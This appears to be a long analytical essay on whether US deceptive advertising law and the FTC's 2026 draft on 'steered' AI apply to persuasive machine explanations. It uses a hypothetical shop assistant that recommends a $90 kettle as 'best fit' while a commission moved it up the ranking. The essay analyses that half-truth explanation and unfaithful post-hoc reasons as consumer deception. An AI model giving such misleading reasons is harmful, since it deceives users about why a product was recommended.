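# Regulating persuasive machine explanations with deceptive advertising law

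## What machine explanations are and what counts as deceptive advertising

A machine explanation is any reason an AI system gives a person for what it recommends. It can be as short as "because you bought hiking boots" or as long as several paragraphs arguing for one mortgage over another. Online shops, streaming services, lenders and chatbots show such reasons to their users. Deceptive advertising law forbids sellers from misleading buyers. In the United States, it is based mainly on one sentence in a federal statute, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, interprets and enforces.

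Computer scientists studied machine explanations as a feature of software, while lawyers separately argued over deceptive advertising in headlines, labels and television spots. The two subjects overlap wherever the software's owner also has something to sell.

### Kinds of explanation

Most research on machine explanations concerns recommender systems, programs that select from a large stock the few items a person may want. The reasons such a program can give depend partly on the information it uses, and Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, classify explanations on that basis. A feature-based explanation connects a property of the item with a person's taste, for example by saying that a coffee is a dark roast and you like dark roasts. A "people like you" explanation comes from collaborative filtering, which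 compares one customer's record with the records of others. Amazon's line "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" is a familiar example. Some systems point to a person's friends. Others ask people what they need and then report how well each item meets those needs. This style has returned with chatbots, because people tell chatbots explicitly what they need.

A comparative explanation compares the recommended item with its alternatives. *Cleo* (2026), which presents a research chatbot for online shopping, predicts that comparisons written for the individual shopper will save mental effort and support informed choices. The wording of a comparison also affects how the shopper sees the items the system did not recommend. A confidence statement, such as "94% match" or "I'm fairly sure this one is right for you", indicates how strongly the system backs its suggestion and may give no other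 reason for it.

Explanations can also be free text. Older systems filled in templates, which were fixed sentences with a gap for the name of a feature or a film, whereas a large language model can write a paragraph of argument for anything. It often writes after a separate program has made the choice, and critics object that a reason produced afterwards need not reflect how the choice was made. *FIRE* (2025) raises this objection to a popular research method, which trains a model to write something like a customer review and counts the result as an explanation. A fluent, plausible review is not evidence of why the system picked the item. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations, in one condition from only the film's title. They concluded that neither people nor other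 models reliably notice non-factual material in such explanations.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it names the factors that produced the recommendation. Some reserve the word "explanation" for an account of how a recommendation came about and use "justification" for an account of why the item may appeal. Halimeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sentences. "This item is recommended based on your purchase history" is an explanation because it describes how the recommendation was made. "You might like this movie because it won a famous documentary award" is a justification, and it could be true even if the system chose the film for a different reason. Most of the literature uses the two words interchangeably, and a shopper who reads "because" on a screen usually cannot tell which one she is getting.

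### What explanations are for

Engineers have wanted machine explanations to persuade for about as long as they have built them. The early medical expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which suggested diagnoses, displayed the rules behind a suggestion so that doctors could check it. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who worked on those systems, also listed acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of an explanation, along with debugging and education. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and two colleagues complained that many recommender systems did not show users how they worked. They also reported that explanations naming a favourite actor or actress were strongly persuasive.

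This account of Herlocker's work comes from Tintarev and Masthoff's 2012 paper *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, which also sets out seven aims that an explanation can serve. Transparency means explaining how the system works. Scrutability means letting users tell the system that it is wrong. Trust, efficiency and satisfaction concern the user's confidence, speed and enjoyment. Effectiveness means helping people make good decisions, and persuasiveness means convincing them "to try or buy".

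An explanation may persuade people to choose an item without helping them choose well. Tintarev and Masthoff detect this with a simple method from earlier work on book recommendations. A person rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. If the first rating minus the second is near zero, the explanation gave an accurate picture, while a large positive difference means it oversold the item. In their own experiments with films and cameras, explanations tailored to the individual did worse on this measure than untailored ones, though people may have enjoyed them more.

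Later surveys still listed persuasion as a purpose of explanations and were more explicit about whom it serves. Nunes and Jannach, in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020), found that helping users judge whether an item suits them was the second most frequent purpose in the studies they reviewed, that a number of other studies pursued persuasion, and that the two can conflict. Chen, Zhang and Wen, in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), identify whom each purpose serves: effectiveness serves users, transparency serves model designers, and persuasiveness serves providers, such as the sellers on a shopping site. On their account, a persuasive explanation succeeds if people click or buy, whether or not it honestly reflects how the model works. They advise designers to decide in advance "how much we can sacrifice on the other perspectives".

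Researchers state this aim openly, and some pursue it for the public good. Halimeh and colleagues wrote explanations to nudge people towards greener coffee and hotels, and the better-worded ones did shift choices. But researchers also describe explanations written to sell as an ordinary product of the technology, which a system can produce without malfunctioning.

### Section 5 and the elements of deception

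Section 5 of the FTC Act declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress added the phrase in 1938 and kept it general because it expected any list of bad practices to go out of date soon. A practice breaks the law if it is either unfair or deceptive. The statute exempts banks and a few other kinds of business, which other regulators oversee, but most AI companies are not exempt. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre wary of heavy regulation, accepts this in its comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal about how Section 5 applies to AI output.

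The working definition of deception comes from a letter. Answering a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) issued its *Policy Statement on Deception*, which reduced decades of cases to three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer;
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- materiality, meaning that the representation, omission or practice is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

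Two commissioners dissented, but the test is still in use. The FTC (2016) restated it in a policy on advertisements whose format disguises them as something else, and both supporters and critics of the agency's newest proposal base their arguments on it.

Intent is not one of the elements of deception, so a seller who sincerely believes a false claim can still break the law by making it. The FTC also does not have to show that the claim deceived any particular consumer. Under the 1983 letter, the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions". The advocacy group Free Press (2026) makes the same point in its comment on the AI proposal.

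Intent can still serve as evidence. If a seller meant an advertisement to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that people who took that message from it read it reasonably. If the seller meant to imply a claim, the agency infers that the claim mattered to buyers. An internal memo about what an advertisement should make people think can therefore help the FTC considerably, though the agency can win without one.

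### Working out what an advertisement claims

The first step in deciding whether an advertisement is deceptive is to identify what it claims, according to the FTC's policy on food advertising. An express claim is stated outright, and its words settle its meaning. An implied claim arises from wording, arrangement and context.

The standard illustration of an implied claim is an old Listerine label that printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The label didn't state that killing germs cures a cold, but the FTC held that the phrase and the list together conveyed it. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the FTC's complaint charged that advertisements presented the product's superiority as "established". Although the word hardly appeared in the advertisements, the FTC found that many of them, viewed as a whole, conveyed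 that the product had been proved superior.

Both decisions depend on net impression, the overall message that a communication leaves. The FTC still quotes a federal appeals court's statement that the agency looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An advertisement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. It can also mislead if its main point is accurate but reasonable people also take away a false secondary message.

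The FTC often decides what an advertisement implies by reading it. When the implied message is less clear, the agency needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a copy test, which is a controlled survey that measures what message an audience took from the advertisement. In one case, the FTC accused a firm of selling unmarked craft goods in Alaska in a way that led tourists to believe native Alaskans had made them by hand. The agency's commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers believed this.

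Advertisers have more freedom with opinions than with facts. The FTC generally does not pursue claims about taste, smell or appearance, or honest opinions whose source and limits the audience understands. It can act on an opinion that the speaker does not hold, that misstates its own basis, or that the listener reasonably hears as a statement of fact. It generally treats expert opinion as fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts. The law does not cover puffery, which is boasting that ordinary people do not take seriously. One company advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

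Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim, express or implied, before they publish it. This is called the substantiation rule. The FTC reasoned, in a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision, that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. If the advertiser has none, that implied claim is false, even if the product later turns out to do everything the advertisement promised. Evidence gathered after publication may persuade the agency to drop a case or narrow an order, but it does not cure the violation.

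An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by weighing the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of checking, and what experts in the field would want to see. It also expects firms to have support for implied claims if the implication is a reasonable reading of the ad. The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same rules to comparisons between brands and tells industry bodies to stop demanding more proof for them than for other claims.

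### The reasonable consumer

US law judges a message by how a reasonable consumer, an ordinary member of its audience, would understand it. A misunderstanding does not make the message deceptive if it is unreasonable and confined to an insignificant few. The FTC gave an example in 1963. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it under that name does not legally deceive them.

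A reading can be reasonable without being the only one, the most common one, or the one a sophisticated buyer would adopt. A note in the 1983 letter states that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

The standard also depends on the audience. If a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it. Terminally ill patients may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure, so the agency judges advertisements aimed at them more strictly. It judges prescription drug advertisements addressed only to doctors more leniently, because doctors know more. The agency is also slower to act over cheap, frequently bought goods that people can easily judge for themselves, reasoning that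 a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie.

### When silence deceives

The law does not require sellers to disclose everything a buyer might like to know in an advertisement. In 1983 the FTC wrote, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers". An omission misleads when people needed the missing fact to avoid drawing a false conclusion from a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation.

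The terms "half-truth" and "pure omission" come from the FTC's 1984 decision in *International Harvester*, which concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to qualify it, and it counts as deception. A pure omission is silence about a fact when nothing said or implied makes that silence misleading. It does not count as deception but may still be unfair, and the FTC treated the manufacturer's silence about the hazard as unfair.

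The distinction is not always clear, because a situation can imply things without anybody speaking. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. In a case against a car dealer, the FTC found that selling a late-model used car at close to list price led buyers to assume that nobody had previously used it in a way that might impair its value. The dealer had to disclose such use even if no salesman had said anything false. Omission cases are therefore usually about what people had been led to expect, and the more a seller has said or suggested, the harder it is to call what was left unsaid a pure omission.

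The obvious remedy for a misleading advertisement is a disclosure, but the FTC accepts one only if it is clear enough to change the message people take away. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, since many readers stop at the headline. In a case against a supermarket chain, the agency agreed with its examiner that few if any readers would read the fine print. Listerine's advertisements formally stated that the product would not absolutely prevent colds, but they went on to promise fewer colds and were still found deceptive. A disclosure made before the sale may also come too late if the seller used deception to make first contact.

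Small print can still be enough to qualify a claim. The FTC let one company use it for a minor qualification. It also cleared a contest advertisement whose headline may have been misleading, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text that corrected the headline.

### What makes a claim material

A misleading claim breaks the law only if it is material. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing. If people would have chosen differently without the deception, it was material and it injured them. Someone who chose a product because of a false claim has been injured in this sense even if the product is good.

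The agency often presumes that a claim or omission is material and does not have to prove it. It presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business would not pay to say something it believed buyers were indifferent to. It also presumes materiality when the seller intended an implied claim, knew or should have known that a claim was false, or omitted a fact it knew or should have known that buyers needed. Information about health, safety, cost, purpose or how well a product works is usually presumed material too. The seller may offer evidence against any of these presumptions.

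Where materiality is not presumed, the FTC may need to prove it with a reliable survey, credible testimony, or evidence that products with the advertised feature sell for more than products without it. If buyers care which species of pine a plank comes from, a seller may not mislead them about it, even if the preference makes no sense. Conversely, a real difference between two products is immaterial if it would not affect anyone's choice.

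### Unfair practices

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. According to a later account by an FTC official, the agency spent part of the 1970s using unfairness to attack whatever it thought offended public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC (1980) responded with a letter that tied unfairness to consumer injury, and in 1994 Congress wrote the core of that letter into the statute. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

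Substantial injury usually means financial loss, sometimes harm to health or safety, and seldom emotional harm. A small loss can be substantial if it affects many people. An injury is reasonably avoidable only if consumers could avoid it in practice. The FTC does not expect shoppers to hire engineers to test every appliance on the market, though in principle they could. When the FTC weighs benefits, it looks at the net effect of a practice, including the burden a remedy would impose. For example, a seller who leaves out complex technical data makes choosing harder but may also charge less.

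According to the 1980 letter, the purpose of the unfairness rule is to stop conduct that "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to people's own decisions. One of the letter's examples is a seller who withholds critical price or performance data, so that buyers cannot compare products. The FTC has used unfairness to force disclosure where the law on deception did not cover the problem. For example, buyers of home insulation could not compare products because the industry had no standard measure of insulating power. The FTC prescribed a single test method and required all sellers to give the resulting figure in their advertisements, including sellers who had made no misleading claim.

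### State law and the European Union

Every American state has its own consumer protection statute, and many are modelled on Section 5. The largest practical difference is that most let consumers sue, which Section 5 does not. The tests can also differ. North Carolina based its statute on Section 5, and its early decisions told courts to look to federal law for guidance, but the lawyer Matthew Sawchak (2012) found that courts there judged unfairness by a list of adjectives, without requiring that the injury be one people could not reasonably avoid. A state court may therefore find conduct unfair that the federal test would allow.

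Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, practices are judged by their effect on an "average consumer" who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". As in the United States, factually correct information can mislead through its overall presentation, and the deception must be likely to change a consumer's decision about a transaction. The European consumer sounds more alert than the American one, because in the United States misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough. National courts decide how the average consumer would react and do not need a survey to do so. If a practice targets a particular group, or foreseeably affects a group that is especially vulnerable to it, the standard is the average member of that group.

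### An invented case: the kettle

A system that produces machine explanations may be steered, meaning designed or instructed to favour an aim other than the user's, such as a sponsor's sales. It may also make sponsored recommendations, which someone has paid to influence.

Suppose a shopper tells the assistant on a shop's website what she wants in a kettle. The assistant recommends a $90 model "because it best fits what you asked for". The shop earns a commission on that model, which moved it from third to first in the system's ranking. The reply describes a rival $55 kettle in one flat sentence and doesn't mention the commission.

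## The case that deception law already covers explanations

In the kettle example, the assistant gave the shopper a reason that left out the commission behind the recommendation. Some people argue that American deception law already covers that reason, because a seller who misstates why it recommends a product has made a misleading claim and is responsible for it whether a person or a program wrote it. They rely on the 1983 test, two settlements with websites that recommended financial products, and a recent FTC proposal about AI systems that pursue hidden aims, and they do not ask for a new statute.

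### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC starts with AI companies' marketing, which presents their products as tools that solve people's problems, and treats it as a promise. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the slogans in the draft, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such slogans that the whole industry claims its systems aim for the best output the technology and available resources allow.

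People who believe that claim will expect a system to pursue the aim they gave it. They will also expect it to try to be accurate unless the company tells them otherwise, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. The FTC accepts that a system balances several aims, such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want it to make things up, as when they ask for a story. It objects when a company steers the system towards an aim that users did not set and would not expect. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) quotes the central sentence, in which the FTC says such companies "are likely to deceive" unless they add adequate disclaimers.

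The FTC considers this deception material because people may pay for a product that does not work as advertised, or may rely on answers that are worse by design. On reliance, it cites a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, which reported that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time.

The theory does not cover ordinary errors. A company does not deceive anyone merely because a technical limitation leads its model to invent a fact, though it may do so by claiming that such errors are rarer than they are. The FTC also does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). Spencer Fane adds that a company's motive makes no difference to the FTC, even if it is profit.

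A company that wants to steer its system can do so lawfully by telling users, but the FTC requires more than a line in the terms of service or a single notice that later marketing obscures. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026), a post published by Stanford Law School, identifies a shift in the burden of proof as the largest change. Today, a company can argue that its customers have no particular beliefs about what its system is built to do. Under the draft, the FTC would presume that they do, and the company would have to show that its disclosure changed those beliefs.

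The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned what a product could do. For example, the agency acted against DoNotPay over the claim that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. The draft concerns a product's aims, which are harder to infer from an advertisement. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) presses this objection. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, argues that "Meet your thinking partner" is puffery and that the agency cannot combine different companies' slogans into one promise by all of them. Under the 1983 test, he writes, the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence for each company and each claim. He adds that the 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, not what they believe about a system's aims.

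### Where the proposal came from and where it stands

The FTC wrote the draft in response to President Trump's Executive Order 14365, not to address cases like the sponsored kettle. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required measures against algorithmic discrimination. The FTC is concerned that a developer facing liability for discriminatory results might quietly alter accurate answers to avoid it. The draft's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) asked the public for experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

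Colorado's law changed while the FTC was working. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the original act, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court halted enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the act with a version that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that the federal ban on deception overrides state law wherever the two conflict. Sayyed answers that a company can obey both by following the state law and disclosing that it does so.

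Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the draft, and the agency accepted comments until 31 July 2026. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final policy statement would not bind courts, because it only describes how the agency intends to apply the statute.

### From ideology to paid recommendations

Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the FTC's reasoning extends beyond its political examples. If marketing can imply that a chatbot is free of hidden ideology, he reasons, it can also imply other things that users might reasonably expect, such as that an AI system recommending products will consider only the user's interests, and not those of "paid partners or advertisers". If users reasonably expect this, a company must meet that expectation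 or clearly disclose that it does not. Moriarty doubts that the present commissioners will pursue AI companies hard, but he thinks they have written a road map for others who might.

The draft supports his reading better than its examples suggest, because the FTC names profit as a possible motive for steering and says that motive is irrelevant. Sayyed, who wants a narrower policy, also insists that the principle must apply to every undisclosed aim or to none, unless evidence shows that people expect one aim and not another. An undisclosed commission is one such aim, and it is easier to document than an ideology.

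Moriarty also identifies two limits on the theory. The first is that the FTC applies deception law to claims about AI models, not to claims by them. Under the draft, a company may give its chatbot any slant, provided it does not state or imply that the chatbot has none. A slanted answer is evidence that the company broke a promise of neutrality, but the FTC does not treat the answer itself as the deceptive statement.

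This matters for explanations because they are statements the system produces. Following the draft, a lawyer for the kettle shopper could argue that the shop promised an assistant that works for its customers and then steered it towards commissions. She could also argue, without relying on the draft, that the sentence "because it best fits what you asked for" is itself a false claim in an advertisement. The shop showed the sentence to a customer to sell her a kettle. Advertisers have always been responsible for the words they use to sell their own goods, and the 1983 test does not depend on who or what wrote them.

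The second argument is weaker against a general-purpose chatbot whose owner doesn't sell kettles. If nobody has paid for the recommendation, it is hard to call the answer an advertisement, and the owner will reply that the answer is protected speech. Once a sponsor has paid to influence the answer, the owner looks much more like the shop.

### International Harvester and the half-truth

Moriarty's other limit comes from *International Harvester*, the case about tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the cap. The FTC's staff argued that offering a tractor for sale implies a basic level of safety, so silence about the hazard was deceptive. The commissioners rejected that argument because treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

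The commissioners had practical reasons for preferring to deal with a seller's silence under the unfairness rule. Buyers hold many mistaken beliefs that the seller did nothing to create, and a seller who fails to correct one often has not deliberately chosen to profit from it. The unfairness rule also let the commissioners weigh the harm against the cost of a warning. Even under that rule, they issued no order, because the company had already notified tractor owners.

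Moriarty thinks the 2026 draft is vulnerable on this ground. The FTC chose not to use unfairness, perhaps because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, distrusts claims about injuries that nobody can measure. The FTC therefore has to rely on a broad implied promise much like the one the commissioners rejected in 1984. If buying a tractor does not imply a promise about fuel caps, opening a chatbot does not obviously imply one about its training.

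The objection has less force against an explanation, because a seller who gives a reason is no longer silent. "Because it best fits what you asked for" is a claim about what decided the recommendation, and it is a half-truth if a commission also decided it. The commissioners' practical worries do not apply either, because the shopper's mistaken belief came from the assistant and the shop profits from it directly.

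How well this reply works depends on the wording. If the assistant had written only "Here is a $90 kettle you could consider", the shop would have said nothing about its reasons, and its silence about the commission would be close to a pure omission. If the assistant had written "You might like this kettle because it has a temperature dial", the sentence would be true however the system made its choice, because it gives a reason to like the kettle without explaining the ranking. To call it a half-truth, a lawyer would have to show that shoppers think it means the kettle was ranked first because of the dial. Some probably do, but a careful company could write all its explanations this way, and deception law would then be much harder to apply.

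The FTC has recently been willing to treat incomplete statements as deceptive. In October 2026 Ferguson sent warning letters to 24 large health care companies about their prices, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter, *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. He wrote that a price disclosure can be deceptive if it omits the physician's fee or covers only part of the expected treatment. A hospital that quotes an accurate price for the operating room may still mislead a patient about the bill, much as an accurate remark about a kettle may mislead a shopper about the ranking. He also wrote that failing to disclose any price at all may be deceptive, which goes further and is hard to reconcile with *International Harvester*. But the letters are only warnings, and no court has ruled on them.

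### The kettle, element by element

The kettle case has to satisfy the same three elements as any other deception case, beginning with a misleading claim. The assistant's sentence claims that no other kettle in the shop fits the request better, and that this kettle came first because of its fit. The shop's system ranked the kettle third before it took the commission into account. If that ranking measured fit, both claims are false, and the lawyer does not need a theory about omissions. If it measured something else, such as popularity, the kettle might really be the best fit, and she would have to argue that the stated reason was untrue or incomplete.

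The FTC judges the reply as a whole, including its one flat sentence about the $55 rival. That sentence may be accurate, but next to warm praise for the $90 model, it can leave the impression that the rival suits the shopper poorly.

The simplest argument may be that the shop lacked substantiation. "Best fits what you asked for" is an objective claim if the shopper asked for objective things, such as a capacity of at least 1.5 litres and a boiling time under four minutes. The shop therefore needed grounds for the claim before making it, and its only record is a ranking that put two other kettles ahead. The FTC could win by showing that the shop had no such grounds, without proving that either of the other kettles was better for the shopper. A language model's ability to write a convincing paragraph about the kettle would not count as grounds.

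The shop might answer that "best" is puffery or a matter of opinion. It would have a point if she had asked for something that would look nice in her kitchen. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to claims that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, and would not apply it to the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice. Even his narrower version would cover much of this case, because it is a matter of fact whether a kettle holds 1.5 litres and whether a commission moved it from third place to first.

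The second element concerns the reasonable consumer. The shop would argue that everyone knows shops promote what earns them money, and that a shopper on a shop's own website should expect it. This is a serious defence against the charge that the assistant implied it was impartial. The FTC would need to show that at least a significant minority of reasonable shoppers took the reply that way. Sayyed's objection to the 90% figure applies here too, because heavy use of the assistant would not show what people believe about commissions. Researchers could find out with a copy test, in which they show shoppers the reply and ask how the assistant chose the kettle. A later section covers experiments with sponsored chatbot answers that bear on the same question. The defence is much weaker against the express claim that this kettle fits the shopper's needs best, because she may know that shops earn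 commissions and still believe a plain statement.

Materiality is probably the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and this one was the only reason the shopper received for spending $35 more. The implied claim of impartiality would be harder. Sayyed notes that the FTC's 1983 letter promised "special caution" about the materiality of some implied claims, though he grants that people may plausibly care whether a system serves a hidden agenda. If the shop had tested the assistant, and its records showed that it sold more $90 kettles with the sentence than without it, the shop could hardly argue that the sentence made no difference.

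Sayyed also cites the FTC's reluctance to act over cheap, frequently bought products, and he thinks this reluctance should extend to many AI services. A kettle does not fit that category especially well, because people buy one every few years and will not learn from using it that another model would have suited them better. The assistant does not fit especially well either, because a user can ask it for advice every day without finding out that a commission shaped the answers.

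A disclosure could fix part of the shop's reply. Placing "We earn a commission on this kettle, and that moved it up our list" next to the recommendation would probably correct the impression that fit alone decided the ranking. A footer saying that the shop "may earn commissions on some products" would not, because it doesn't mention this kettle or the ranking. Disclosures between these two are open to argument. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), expects companies to ask where a disclosure must appear, how often they must repeat it, and how they can explain technical behaviour without overwhelming people. Even a clear disclosure about commissions would not make "best fits" true if two other kettles fit better.

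The shop is unlikely to avoid liability by objecting that it rents the language model from another company and cannot see inside it. Deception does not require intent, and both Arnold & Porter and Spencer Fane warn that businesses deploying somebody else's model could face enforcement under the draft. In this case, the shop itself added the commission to the ranking.

### LendEDU and Credit Karma

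The FTC has already acted against companies that sold recommendations they presented as impartial. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards. It told readers that its information was objective and that payments from lenders did not affect its ratings. In a complaint announced in 2020, the FTC alleged that lenders could buy higher positions and better star ratings. It also alleged that most of the positive reviews of LendEDU on another website came from the company's employees, their families and their friends. The company and three of its managers settled, paid $350,000 and accepted an order forbidding such misrepresentations.

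LendEDU's ranked table served the same purpose as the assistant's reply, and in both cases money moved products up the list. But LendEDU had expressly promised objectivity. The kettle shop made no such general promise, so its lawyers would say that the precedent does not apply. The shop did, however, give a reason for recommending the $90 kettle, and if that reason was false, the FTC would have an express statement to challenge there too.

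The Credit Karma case also resembles the kettle case in that the company addressed its claims to individuals. Credit Karma collects financial information from its members and shows them offers for credit cards and loans. The FTC alleged in 2022 that it told members they were "pre-approved" for offers or had "90% odds" of approval. For many offers, the FTC said, lenders rejected almost a third of applicants. The rejected applicants had wasted their time, and the lenders' credit checks could lower their credit scores. The company agreed to pay $3 million and to stop making deceptive claims about approval.

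Those phrases are the kind of confidence statement that recommender systems produce, and a member would naturally read them as reasons to apply. The FTC treated the words on the screen as Credit Karma's own claims and did not need a separate advertisement promising that the website would be accurate, which answers part of Moriarty's point about claims by a model. The FTC also relied on the company's own experiments as evidence that the wording mattered. Members clicked more often on offers marked "pre-approved" than on offers that described their odds as excellent.

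It was easier to prove that the claim was false in that case than it would be with the kettle. A lender's rejection shows that a member was not approved, but no similar event shows a shopper why an assistant chose a product, so investigators would need the shop's ranking data, its instructions to the model, or both.

Neither case produced a ruling. Companies that settle with the FTC usually admit nothing, and no judge examines the legal theory closely. In a letter about the planned policy statement, TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes broad readings of the FTC's powers, observed that none of the agency's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits either. It argued that the agency therefore could not yet summarise settled law as it did in 1983. The settlements are good evidence of how the FTC sees its own powers, but weaker evidence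 of what a court would allow.

### Promises about advertising

Some AI companies have made promises much like LendEDU's. In September 2025, OpenAI let people buy products inside ChatGPT and took a fee from the merchant. It said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, but when several merchants sold the same product, whether a merchant offered this form of checkout was one factor in ranking them. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it would label them and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers, and that they would not influence those answers. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its replies.

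If a company has said that advertisers do not influence its answers, the hardest step in the FTC's theory disappears, because nobody has to infer an industry-wide promise from slogans or survey people about what they expect. Sayyed himself accepts that traditional deception analysis applies without modification to an express, falsifiable claim about what an AI system can do, and a claim about whether advertisers influence it is just as falsifiable. The question then becomes the factual one of whether a payment changed the answer.

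But express promises protect only the customers of companies that make them. A company that intends to sell influence over its recommendations can say nothing about it, and it then faces less legal risk than a company that made a promise and broke it once. The FTC's theory of implied promises would narrow this gap, which is a reason to want some version of it despite Sayyed's criticisms.

### State suits over chatbots

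The attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas have used deception law in a more conventional way, suing Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI. According to the complaints, as Moriarty describes them, Snap insisted that My AI was safe and appropriate for young people, while the chatbot gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. The states argue that these answers made Snap's assurances deceptive. Moriarty considers this a straightforward use of the law.

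Before the 2026 draft, Ferguson took a different view in a related federal case. He dissented when the FTC referred its complaint against Snap to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint's use of Section 5 was wrong and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so his objection may rest on details outsiders cannot see. Moriarty nevertheless finds the dissent hard to reconcile with a policy under which a company can deceive people through implied promises.

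In the states' suits, as in the FTC's draft, the deceptive claim is the company's assurance, and the chatbot's answers are the evidence against it. A suit over the kettle could go further and allege that the assistant's answer is itself the deceptive claim. Credit Karma's settlement somewhat supports this approach when the company addressing the customer also profits from her choice.

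## The case that explanations are protected speech or opinion

A company accused of deceiving customers through its assistant's answers can reply that the answers are speech, which the First Amendment protects from government control, or opinions, which nobody can prove false. Most people who made this argument in 2026 were responding to the FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy, and they were thinking more about politics than about consumer products. ICLE and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the argument in comments to the agency. So did Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three advocacy groups that often urge the FTC to pursue technology companies, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). Keith Fentonmiller, who spent more than two decades as a senior attorney in the FTC's advertising division, made it in Techdirt's *The FTC's National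 Nanny Returns* (2026).

### Steering as editing

A newly trained language model continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely. It becomes a usable assistant only after the company decides which answers to reward and what instructions to give it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude from this that there is no neutral, unaltered version that the FTC could tell a company to restore.

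For its critique *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, so nobody could show that a company had steered its model away from the best list.

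The objectors compare such design choices to an editor's. Their main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but it explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in its main feed, and that a state may not change that mix to correct what it considers bias. ICLE extends this reasoning to AI companies, which select training material and set policies for what their models produce. Fentonmiller wrote in Techdirt, "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing." *Comments of the R Street Institute* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026) compares AI systems to video games, which can promote political values without announcing them before the sale and still receive full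 First Amendment protection.

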